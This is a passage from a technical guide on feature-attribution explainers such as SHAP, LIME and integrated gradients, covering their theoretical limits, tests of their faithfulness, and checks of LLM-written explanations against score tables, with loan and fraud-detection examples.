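*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) object more strongly. They call a feature relevant only if it appears in at least one minimal rule, meaning a rule that guarantees the prediction and would stop doing so if any condition were dropped. The OR function shows that an irrelevant feature can still get a nonzero score. For a payment from a new device with a domestic address, "the device is new" guarantees an output of 1, and the address appears in no minimal rule. Yet if the reference is all four combinations of the two signs, equally likely, the address gets a score of −0.125, because learning that it was domestic would lower the expected output if the device were still unknown.

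The papers also prove that an irrelevant feature can score higher than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can score exactly 0. The second paper shows that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. The word "refutation" seems too strong, since −0.125 is the correct result of the Shapley formula. But the proofs do refute the assumption, made in many narrations, that the features at the top of a SHAP list are the facts that settled the prediction.

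### Choose the reference to fit the question

In the lender's linear formula, switching the reference from average to approved applicants changed which feature came first. A new reference can also show a difference that the old one hid. Suppose the fraud classifier's reference changes from a payment with neither sign to all four combinations of signs. Its average output is then 0.25 under AND, 0.5 under the average and 0.75 under OR, and each sign's score for the customer's payment becomes 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively. An output of 1 is unusual under AND and common under OR, so there is more to explain under AND. A reader who sees 0.125 without the base value of 0.75 could easily conclude that the signs hardly mattered.

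Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP scores measured from the average output address "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the output being explained and E(f(x)) is the average, but this may not be a question anyone has asked. If half of a lender's applicants get a probability of 0.1 and half get 0.9, the average is 0.5, and no applicant is near it. A refused applicant more likely wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved them, so approved applicants may be a better reference.

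That choice improves the comparison, but the scores still don't show which way to change a feature to raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 0.5 and someone with x = 1.5 both get an output of 1.75, so both have a score of +1.75. A small increase in x raises the first person's output and lowers the second's. Using an approved reference group would not fix this, since the two scores are equal for any single base value.

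### Features that move together

In the definition of v(S), values from the reference fill in the missing features, and the explainer can draw those values in two ways. Suppose it has fixed an applicant's income and needs a value for debt. It can draw debts from all reference applicants, which gives a marginal average, or only from those with a similar income, which gives a conditional average. The two averages are the same if income and debt are unrelated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, which is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal one.

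Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right all along and the definition was wrong. Their example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1, with each case equally likely. The classifier outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For a case in which both are 1, the outputs are:

| Features known | Conditional | Marginal |
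|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of first feature | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score of second feature | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional method gives half the credit to the second feature, which the classifier never uses. Learning that this feature is 1 reveals that the first is 1 too, so the expected output rises. Under the Shapley rule, a player who contributes nothing gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues explain that this rule holds for v, the function that averages over missing features, and not for the classifier f. The second feature's score is consistent with the rule because the feature contributes to v.

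They argue for the marginal average on causal grounds. A classifier's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. The effect of one input can therefore be found by setting it by hand and letting the other inputs vary as they usually do, which is what the marginal average does. For this reason, they warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

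Some researchers want a feature to receive credit even if the classifier ignores it. A lender might use postcodes as a stand-in for race, for example, and a conditional score for race could help to expose this. But the score would measure the information that race carries about the output. If the classifier never received race as an input, a letter saying "your race counted against you" would be wrong about the inputs, even if the injustice were real.

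Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. One drawback of the conditional method is that the scores depend on which features are on the list. In the fraud classifier under AND, with both signs present and each independently present in half of the reference payments, the new device and the foreign address score 0.375 each. Adding a third feature that always matches the foreign address, such as a foreign time zone, raises the device's score to 0.417 and gives the address and the time zone 0.167 each. The classifier's output for every possible payment is unchanged, but the device now scores much higher than the address, and the address and the time zone together score less than the address did alone. One remedy is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, but the scores then depend on causal knowledge that someone has to supply.

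The marginal method has a different problem, because it creates cases that could never occur. If the features include a loan's amount, length and monthly repayment, drawing a new length by itself produces a loan whose repayment doesn't match its amount and length. No such loan appears in the training data, so the classifier's output for it may be close to arbitrary, but that output still enters the score. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this weakness by building classifiers that discriminated on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones, so that the explanations made the classifiers look fair.

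The marginal average seems better for explaining what a classifier's output depends on, because it cannot give credit to a feature the classifier ignores. However, it requires a warning when features are strongly related. TreeSHAP can compute either average, so the prompt should state which one was used. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no overall ranking can reflect each retrained model, stay the same across retrained models and rank every feature.

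### The scores explain a probability, not a refusal

Günther and colleagues note that it is standard to compute SHAP from the classifier's numerical output, even when the final result is a yes or a no. The SHAP formula does not include the lender's threshold.

Suppose the average applicant has a 40% probability of being a bad risk, and the lender refuses anyone at 25% or above. An applicant at 30% is refused. The scores must add up to 30 − 40 = −10 percentage points, and they might be −6 for income, −3 for credit history and −1 for the length of the loan. All three scores are favourable, so they correctly explain why this applicant is a better risk than average but give no reason for the refusal. If the narrator is prompted for the main factors behind the decision, it may present these favourable factors as grounds for refusing, or make something up.

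An applicant can be refused despite having only favourable scores if the base value is already on the refusal side of the threshold. This is a real possibility in the loan study, where the threshold was strict enough that most test applicants were refused. An applicant can also be approved with only unfavourable scores if the base value is well on the approval side.

It helps to use a different reference. If approved applicants average 15%, the same applicant's scores must add up to +15 points, so at least one must be unfavourable. One can also run the explainer on the decision itself, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. The scores then relate to crossing the threshold, but the function now jumps from 0 to 1 like AND or OR, so equal scores can again be consistent with different answers about what would have changed the decision.

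Comparing a score with the distance to the threshold also doesn't show whether removing a sign would change the decision. Suppose the fraud classifier holds payments at 0.6 or above. The customer's output of 1 is 0.4 over the threshold, and each sign scores 0.5 against a payment with neither. Under OR, removing one sign leaves the output at 1, so the payment is still held even though the sign's score is larger than 0.4.

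### Complete and linear scores can be no better than a guess

The model with one feature and two people at +1.75 is a small case of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear if its scores for a model that is a sum of separate parts equal the sums of its scores for those parts. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

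Roughly speaking, the theorem also requires two conditions. The classifier must come from a family flexible enough that its behaviour near the applicant does not determine its behaviour elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. The reference must include cases that are not close to the applicant.

A rule might use the scores to predict whether a small increase in one feature would raise a classifier's output. If the rule is guaranteed to be right 80% of the time for classifiers whose output would rise, it can be guaranteed to be right at most 20% of the time for those whose output would not. Answering "yes" at random 80% of the time, without looking at the scores, would do equally well.

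With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the average output. Two classifiers can share both numbers, and therefore have the same score, while one slopes up at the applicant's value and the other slopes down. Linearity helps extend this problem to many features. If a classifier adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's SHAP score is its function's value minus that function's average, and the function's local slope can still be positive or negative.

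Bilodeau and colleagues draw two practical consequences. First, the scores alone cannot guarantee even the right direction to change a feature, so they are not enough for recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better result. Second, a score cannot reliably establish whether the output near this case responds at all to a spurious feature, meaning one the classifier ought not to use. So the loan letter's advice to shorten the loan may be good, but it does not follow from the positive score for the loan's length.

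The theorem describes the worst case and does not estimate how often SHAP points the wrong way on ordinary loan data. On a nearly straight function, SHAP will usually point the right way. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not cover LIME if LIME's scores do not add up to the required difference, but that does not guarantee that LIME will succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the classifier repeatedly on cases that bear on it. For the loan letter, that would mean rerunning the forest with a term of 18 months.

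### What scores reveal about other cases

Günther and colleagues set a weaker requirement than Bilodeau and colleagues. They count scores as informative if the scores add some information about other cases, even without settling any particular question.

Their definition starts with a family of functions, F, that represents what the reader already knows about the classifier, such as that it is a linear model or a decision tree. The prediction narrows F to the functions that give the same output for this case, and the explanation narrows it again to those that would also receive the same scores. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other cases, the functions left after the explanation can produce fewer patterns of outputs than those left after the prediction alone.

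Exact SHAP scores provably fail this test when trees can be any size. With the marginal average, an applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree with enough branches can isolate any finite sample of cases that share none of the applicant's values, putting each in a tiny region that also avoids those values. It can then assign each case any output without changing the applicant's scores.

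A classifier that adds up separate functions of each feature has the same problem if those functions are trees of any depth. SHAP works best on such classifiers because it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. But a reader who learns the exact contribution for one income still knows nothing about the contribution for a slightly higher income.

Günther and colleagues prove an equally severe result for gradients, the slopes at a single point, which are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. If ripples too small to affect any prediction noticeably are added to a linear function, the slope at one point may be the slope of a ripple. The researchers expect many such results to carry over to explanations derived from the gradient.

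Related features make SHAP scores even less informative. If two features are always equal, so that all real cases lie on a diagonal line, marginal SHAP scores can be uninformative even for functions that are constant on the squares of a coarse grid and average zero. The scores depend partly on the function's outputs away from the line, where no real case falls, and those outputs can vary freely. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so even reading a thousand narrations may not be enough to understand a complicated classifier.

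The scores can be informative if the classifier is known to be simple or robust. For SHAP on trees, a limit on depth is enough. Gradients become informative if both their size and how fast they can change are limited, since a slope at one point then constrains the outputs nearby. A narration could include such a limit alongside the scores, such as the tree's maximum depth. Günther and colleagues say that their results do not make post-hoc explanations wrong or useless, and that people can still use these explanations as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging code.

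Both halves of the result have limits. The negative half concerns only what can be ruled out with certainty. It counts even contrived functions as possible, although training on real data may make most of the possible functions very unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. The positive half uses a weak standard, since an explanation counts as informative if it excludes anything at all. For trees, the proof that an explanation excludes anything relies on samples with more cases than the maximum number of leaves at a given depth. At a depth of 20 that is more than a million cases, so an applicant gains very little in practice from learning that the lender's tree has at most 20 levels.

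## Test the scores against the classifier

The worked examples so far used scores calculated exactly from known formulas. A real explainer often samples or approximates, and it uses settings that somebody chose, so its scores can be wrong even by its own definition. Even exact scores can be a poor answer to the question a narration addresses. Anyone with access to the classifier can check for both problems. It makes sense to run the quick tests first, since scores that fail them don't need the slower ones.

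### Repeat the calculation

The simplest test is to run the explainer again on the same case with a different random seed. TreeSHAP can compute exact scores, which will not change. Scores from LIME and KernelSHAP can change, because LIME uses randomly altered copies of the case and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any classifier, samples random groups of features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation on a fixed classifier and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP.

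The same study measured how the score for age changed when people's ages were grouped into bands. KernelSHAP's score changed by more than its own noise in all six conditions tested, but LIME's did so in only two. In the other four, a LIME user could not have distinguished the effect of the bands from the effect of running LIME again. If the scores of two features differ by less than the noise, a narration should not rank one above the other.

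Anyone repeating the calculation needs to use exactly the same inputs. When ages were grouped into bands, between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP scores but no change in the predicted class. This is not necessarily an error, because the researchers proved that, for KernelSHAP, banding the ages amounts to explaining a slightly different case against a slightly different reference.

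Summary figures are also worth recalculating before they appear in a narration. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of explanations for credit-risk models, corrects a figure from an earlier draft, which had credited the top five features with "almost 75%" of the total importance. The share recalculated from the stored SHAP scores was 67.4%, and it took eight of the 17 features to reach 80%.

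The next check is to add up the scores. SHAP scores should sum to the output minus the base value, and integrated gradients should sum to the output minus the baseline's output. A mismatch often means that the scores and the output are on different scales. Some explainers work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If an applicant has a 70% probability of being a bad risk and the average is 40%, the scores should total 0.30 in probabilities but 1.25 in log-odds. A narrator that receives log-odds scores alongside a probability may well describe the scores as percentage points.

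The sum also shows whether integrated gradients used enough steps along its path. The product of two features is a smooth version of AND, and each feature should score 0.5. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points, ending at the real input, gives each feature 0.6, for a total of 1.2 instead of 1. With 30 points, the total is 1.03.

Checking the total is nearly worthless for KernelSHAP, because the method forces its scores to add up to the right total however few groups it samples. With any method, a correct total doesn't show that it is divided correctly among the features. The refused applicant's scores against average applicants were −0.20, 0 and −0.20, but −0.40, 0 and 0 would also add up to −0.40.

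### Scramble the classifier

Scores that describe a classifier should change if the classifier does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers, using explainers that produce heat maps of important pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the new maps with the original. Randomizing the weights erased what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed.

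Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using a classifier. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a person would not have discovered the failure by looking at the maps.

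When the top layers were randomized, the signs of the integrated gradients scores almost immediately lost all relation to the original signs, but the outline of the bird stayed visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. One factor in each score is the difference between the input and the baseline, which doesn't depend on the network. Loan data could have the same problem, since an applicant's most unusual values tend to get large scores for many different classifiers. A narration that lists the important features without their directions might then read much the same for a good classifier and a randomized one.

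Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. This version of the test suits the loan forest, which has no layers of weights to scramble. A lender could quickly retrain the forest on 800 shuffled outcomes and see whether the scores for the same applicants change.

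The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition, but it is not sufficient, because an explainer that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass.

### Remove the top-ranked features

A more demanding test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. If the scores are accurate, the output should fall further than when the same number of features are removed at random. For text, testers usually replace words with a mask, a placeholder for a missing word. For a loan application, they might fill in an average value.

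Exact Shapley scores can fail this test. In the fraud example, each warning sign scored 0.5 whether the classifier combined the signs with AND, an average or OR, although removing one sign changes the output most under AND and not at all under OR.

Removing features one at a time can even seem to reverse the ranking. Suppose the fraud classifier outputs 0.7 if the device is new, the address is foreign, or both, plus 0.3 if the customer pays at night. A night payment with a new device and a foreign address gets an output of 1. Compared with a payment that has none of the three features, the exact Shapley scores are 0.35 for the new device, 0.35 for the foreign address and 0.30 for the hour. If a tester removes the device, the output stays at 1, because the address alone is enough to add the 0.7. If the tester instead removes the hour, which has the lowest score, the output falls to 0.7. This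 doesn't make the scores wrong, since they average over many combinations of features and the tester tries only one.

When the scores disagree with a removal test, that is a reason to look more closely at the classifier, but it doesn't prove that the explainer made a mistake. Removing several features one after another without restoring them helps, because the output falls by 0.7 once both the device and the address are gone. Recomputing the scores after each removal also helps. Without the device, the address's score rises to 0.70, and the ranking then matches the effect of the next removal.

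A more serious problem is that removal can create inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original network did badly mainly because its training had not included such photographs.

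In a test like that, almost any ranking seems to pick out important pixels. Tabular data has the same risk, because filling in an average loan length can create an impossible loan, which is also a problem for marginal SHAP scores.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the solution and called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Run the explainer on every picture in the training and test sets.
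2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy. The lower it is, the better the explainer was at finding the pixels that mattered.

The study tested 18 explainers on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each combination of explainer, dataset and share of pixels removed. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two methods did far better. Both score many noisy copies of each picture, then one averages the squares of the scores and the other takes their variance.

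Those results were influential for several years, but Song, Cha and Seo give good reason to discount them in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; updated version presented at a 2026 workshop). They blurred the explainers' heat maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses no information about the classifier, so it can't make a map more faithful. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81.

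This is probably because blurry maps remove solid patches, which are harder to fill in from the surrounding pixels. Song and colleagues compared two rankings that ignored the classifier and so could not explain it. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation.

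Retraining also means testing a different network from the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original relied on the missing inputs. One of their demonstrations, on artificial data, shows the difficulty. The data had 16 features, of which only four contained the answer. When they removed the other 12 first, without retraining, a linear model quickly got worse, and they took this as evidence that tests without retraining mislead. But the same noise affected all 16 features, and a linear model can use the 12 to cancel it out of the four, so the original model probably did depend on the 12. Retraining shows which features contain information about the right answer, but a refused applicant wants to know what the classifier that refused them depended on.

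### Train the classifier to handle gaps

Another solution is to train the classifier on texts with missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model often adapted to classify text. They left half of the texts in each training batch intact. In each of the others, they masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all. They could then test the resulting classifier on texts with missing words without retraining it.

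Across 16 datasets, this training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. The benefit was clearest when the researchers masked every word. The best a classifier can do in that case is always guess the most common class. The specially trained classifiers matched that accuracy, and the ordinary ones fell below it. In a statistical test of the networks' internal activity, masked texts consistently resembled the training data only with the special training, though such a test can't prove that there is no difference.

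The researchers then ran a removal test on the classifier. They masked the top-ranked words a few at a time, recomputing the scores after each round, and did the same with random words for comparison. On short film reviews, accuracy averaged about 52 percentage points lower than under random masking when the words were ranked by leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and records the change in output. It was about 32 points lower for integrated gradients. For gradients multiplied by the input, it was about 4 points higher, so that ranking was worse than a random one.

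Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because it masks words to compute its scores, and the test also masks words to judge them. Special training makes the outputs for incomplete inputs more meaningful, but OR would still cause trouble because the training doesn't turn a Shapley score into the effect of removing one word. The training is also no help with a classifier already in use unless its owner is willing to retrain it. A lender could in principle do something similar by blanking random fields in its training data.

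Most classifiers have had no such training, so some newer benchmarks remove words only partially. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, tested eight explainers on a film-review classifier. They used partial removal for two of their four measures of faithfulness because they regard complete removal as inaccurate. They describe DeepLIFT as the most faithful explainer overall, but in their figures it comes first on only one of the four measures. Plain gradients come first on both partial-removal measures and last on a measure that drops the top-ranked words entirely. Calling an explainer "faithful" therefore means very little without naming the test.

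SHAP came first on all three measures of how well the scores matched words people had marked as reasons. That is evidence of plausibility, but it is no reason to choose SHAP for its faithfulness.

### Plant a cue with a known effect

None of these tests can compare the scores with a known correct answer, because nobody knows in advance what the classifier depends on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created a known answer by planting a cue and training classifiers to rely on it. This imitated a fault that earlier researchers had found in film-review classifiers, which learned to ignore most of a review if it contained a phrase such as "3 out of 10".

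The researchers invented words that did not appear in the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labeled each copy by a rule based on those words. In the simplest rule, a single word determined the label. In another, a word counted only if a second word was also present. In the hardest, the label depended on the order of two words. The altered copies increased the size of each dataset by 20%.

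They then checked that the classifiers used the cue. On new texts containing it, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Since nothing else in those texts could have predicted the label, an explainer should rank the planted words highest.

Some of the most popular versions of the explainers did badly, even with simple cues. Results depended heavily on details that papers often leave out, such as the baseline for integrated gradients or whether the explainer used probabilities or the raw outputs they are computed from. One method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well on BERT, a language model related to RoBERTa.

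Planting a cue gives the strongest evidence that an explainer can find a particular type of shortcut. But the classifier trained on the cue is different from the one in use, and Bastings and colleagues found that results varied with the model and the task. Planted cues are also decisive, unlike most real features. In the credit audit, importance was spread over many features, and an explainer that reliably finds one decisive word may still be poor at dividing importance among eight features with modest influence. A lender could at least test whether its explainer finds a planted cue by adding a column that determines the outcome to a copy of its data and training a second forest on it.

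### Compare explainers

Running a second explainer is easy and common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their direction instead.

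They had no good way to settle these differences. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One person interviewed earlier had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. This person regarded only the first as a reason to trust the prediction, in effect choosing the explanation that sounded more plausible.

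Explainers can still rank the same features differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the whole dataset, but the order of those eight matched only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that could easily have arisen by chance. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature, home ownership, eleventh. The top factor named in a narration would therefore have depended on which explainer the bank used.

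Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They want researchers to report the choices behind each one, such as the reference. A checker can also run both explainers with the same reference and output scale. If the disagreement disappears, the original two sets of scores measured different things.

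Any remaining disagreement between LIME and SHAP can be useful. With settings that favour nearby copies, LIME scored the warning signs higher than SHAP did under AND, and lower under OR. A LIME weight well below the SHAP score may therefore mean that either of two features is enough without the other, so neither is necessary. Rerunning the classifier can confirm this.

Agreement between explainers is weak evidence that their scores reflect a classifier's reasoning. SHAP and integrated gradients always agree on the lender's linear formula, so a second set of scores adds no evidence there. They also agree on AND and OR, although neither method's scores distinguish the two. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the level of agreement as something developers can adjust during training. After such training, agreement shows that the training worked, so the scores need another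 test. Sarpong and Commey's survey notes that someone can also build a classifier that makes explainers produce misleading scores while its predictions hardly change.

### Change a feature and rerun the classifier

The most direct way to test a claim about what a prediction depends on is to make the change the claim describes and run the classifier again. To test the loan letter's advice about a shorter term, we would change the term from 48 months to 18 in the applicant's record, rerun the forest, and check whether the probability of being a bad risk drops below 25%. This test needs no theory of importance, and its result is exact for that applicant and that change.

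A few more runs of the classifier can settle claims about combinations of features. The fraud classifier needs four runs: both signs, only the device, only the address, and neither. If each sign alone gives an output of 1, the letter can include the claim that either one would have been enough. For the three features in the loan letter, eight runs cover every combination of the applicant's values and one chosen alternative for each. These runs take far less computation than ROAR and are more relevant to the applicant.

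The alternatives have to be realistic. If the application includes a monthly repayment, a shorter term should raise it, so the test should change both. The result covers only the values tried. A forest's output changes in jumps and can both rise and fall as the term gets longer, so approval at 18 months doesn't guarantee approval at 24.

Reruns are needed because scores may not reliably predict the results of such changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this on 116 internal features of a language model. The researchers scored the features with SHAP and integrated gradients, then altered them and measured the effects. The size of a score correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28), and they found no significant relationship between the scores and the direction of the effect. In the linear version of the experiment,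 the weights of a simple linear model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

Internal features of a language model are very different from loan applications, and SHAP may do much better on a simple forest. But nearly every narration reports the direction of a feature's effect, so it is worth rerunning the classifier a few times to check that direction before telling applicants what to change.

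### When a language model proposes the scores

The narrators described so far receive scores from an explainer. Some researchers have instead asked a language model to work out the scores itself.

In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 with 16 altered copies of a case, showing how each feature and the classifier's output had changed, and asked it to rank the features by importance. They labeled the features with letters so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on background knowledge about lending. On tabular data such as credit records, its rankings scored better than SHAP's on average and about as well as LIME's when LIME also had only 16 copies. When the researchers instead showed GPT-4 a few examples of another explainer's rankings, its imitations were about as faithful to the classifier as the originals.

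LIME's win over SHAP is less impressive than it sounds, because both of the study's tests suit LIME better. For logistic regression, the researchers took the model's weights as the correct ranking. The weights in the lender's formula are 0.5 for income, −0.4 for debt and 0.3 for time in the job, so the correct order would be income, debt, time in the job for every applicant. But the exact SHAP scores for the refused applicant rank income and debt equally, so the test would count correct SHAP scores as partly wrong. For neural networks, the researchers added small amounts of noise to the top-ranked features, which favours methods that measure how the model responds to small changes near the case.

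GPT-4 also did well on text. On Amazon reviews, removing GPT-4's top three words changed the classifier's output 35% more than the random comparison did. For LIME, the figure was 30% with 16 copies and about 41% with its usual, larger number.

A harder task gave a very different result. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Zhou, Saha and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a classifier that judges whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. The classifier was a version of BioLinkBERT, a language model for biomedical text. The researchers chose 200 studies, deliberately including many that were difficult for the classifier. GPT-4o had to score every word or word fragment, about 400 per study.

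GPT-4o could run the classifier through a tool. It masked each fragment individually, then tried ten rounds of combinations of its own choosing, with 10 to 30 combinations in each round. Finally, it wrote down a score for every fragment. To test the scores, the researchers masked fragments in order of importance and averaged how far the predicted probability moved in the expected direction:

| Explainer | Average movement |
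|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, shown the words | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, shown only their positions | 0.025 |

The test may favour SHAP, which computes its scores by masking, but integrated gradients did equally well without masking. Reversing the signs of GPT-4o's scores made the results worse, so it hadn't just mixed up plus and minus. It treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, while SHAP, integrated gradients and the human appraisal criteria all counted it against a study. GPT-4o ran several hundred masked versions of a typical study, compared with 86 for SHAP on a text of 512 fragments, so it had plenty of data.

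GPT-4o's prompt contained all of those single-fragment results. Copying them out would have produced ordinary leave-one-out scores, so GPT-4o seems to have had trouble handling hundreds of small numbers. This may also explain why GPT-4 did so much better in the earlier study, where it ranked a short list of features or picked out a few words.

Each explanation cost about a dollar and took longer than either of the standard methods. The researchers tried only two prompts, on the November 2024 version of one language model, so their result is weak evidence about newer ones. A newer model that can write and run code could call a standard SHAP program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and the checker would then be testing SHAP.

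## Check the written explanation against the scores

The language model that writes the explanation can distort the scores, even if they pass every test against the classifier. A checker can compare the text with the scores without running the classifier. This takes little compute, but it can't establish whether the scores describe the classifier accurately.

### What a narration can carry

A narrator with no access to the classifier works like this:

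text = N(scores, x, output, u)

N is the narrator with its fixed instructions, x is the applicant's data, and u stands for the random choices a language model makes while writing. The classifier, f, is not on the right-hand side. It can affect the text only through the scores and the output, so

P(text | scores, x, output, f) = P(text | scores, x, output)

The text is conditionally independent of the classifier, given the scores, the case and the output. That means that if you have read the prompt, learning which classifier the bank runs won't help you predict what the narrator will write.

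For the payment from a new device with a foreign address, the output was 1 and each sign scored 0.5 whether the classifier was AND, OR or the average, so the narrator gets the same prompt in all three cases. If it writes "either sign alone would have been enough" in 20% of its letters, it does so at that rate for every classifier, although the sentence is true only under OR. A better narrator may change the rate, but the rate will still be the same for all three.

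General knowledge can make such a sentence more likely to be true. If most banks' fraud systems work like OR, a narrator that has learned this from its training data will often be right. But its explanation is still a guess based on fraud systems in general, so a bank whose system works like AND would get the same letter.

The independence would fail if the narrator had a tool that runs the classifier, as GPT-4o did in the study of medical texts. It would also fail if developers had trained the narrator on the classifier's outputs, or if somebody reran the classifier and threw away letters that turned out to be false. A shared source of data can also break it. The German Credit data is public, so a narrator may have learned some of the same patterns as a forest trained on it. If the prompt contains further facts about the classifier, such as the depth of its trees, the equation still holds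 once we add those facts to the list.

### Extract the claims and compare them with the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues devised a check that later studies have adopted:

1. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narration and a list of the classifier's features, but not the scores.
2. For each feature in the narration, the extractor records the stated value, the direction in which the feature pushed the prediction, and its place in the order of importance. If the narration gives no value, the extractor leaves a blank.
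3. An ordinary program compares these records with the prompt and counts the matches.

The program calculates value accuracy, direction accuracy and rank accuracy separately, each with the same formula:

accuracy = Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*) / (n − m)

- xⱼ is what the narration states about feature j, and xⱼ* is what the prompt contains.
- δ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The sum leaves out blanks.
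- n is the number of features checked, and m is the number of blanks.

Suppose a careless narrator had written the loan letter:

| Feature | In the prompt | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 48 months, against, 1st | 36 months, against, 1st |
| Account balance | 0–200 DM, against, 2nd | no figure, against, 3rd |
| Credit history | "critical", in favour, 3rd | "critical", against, 2nd |

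The letter gives two values, one of which is correct, so its value accuracy is 1/2, or 50%. Its direction accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, and its rank accuracy is 1/3, or 33%. Rank accuracy tends to look low because swapping two features counts as two errors.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a blank as correct and divides by n, which would raise this letter's value accuracy to 67%, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. A narrator can also score well by omitting features. If the letter had not mentioned the credit history, its direction accuracy would be 100%, so a checker also needs to count how many of the top features the text covers.

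Extractors can misread a text, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested theirs on 60 narrations generated after shuffling the scores among the features. The extractor found errors in all 60. It also wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narrations written by people. Seven other human narrations contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording. The shuffling test was fairly easy because shuffling usually puts several errors into one text, and the extractor had to catch only one. Even ignoring this, 60 out of 60 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%.

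Vague wording causes much of the trouble. In a narration where one factor "slightly" improved a team's odds and another gave them a "minor" boost, people could reasonably disagree about which mattered more.

The three accuracies measure how well the written explanation matches the score table, so they apply to the classifier only if the table is faithful to it. Suppose a programming error reversed the sign of every score. A narrator that copied the table perfectly would get 100% for direction, even though every direction in its letter would be wrong about the classifier.

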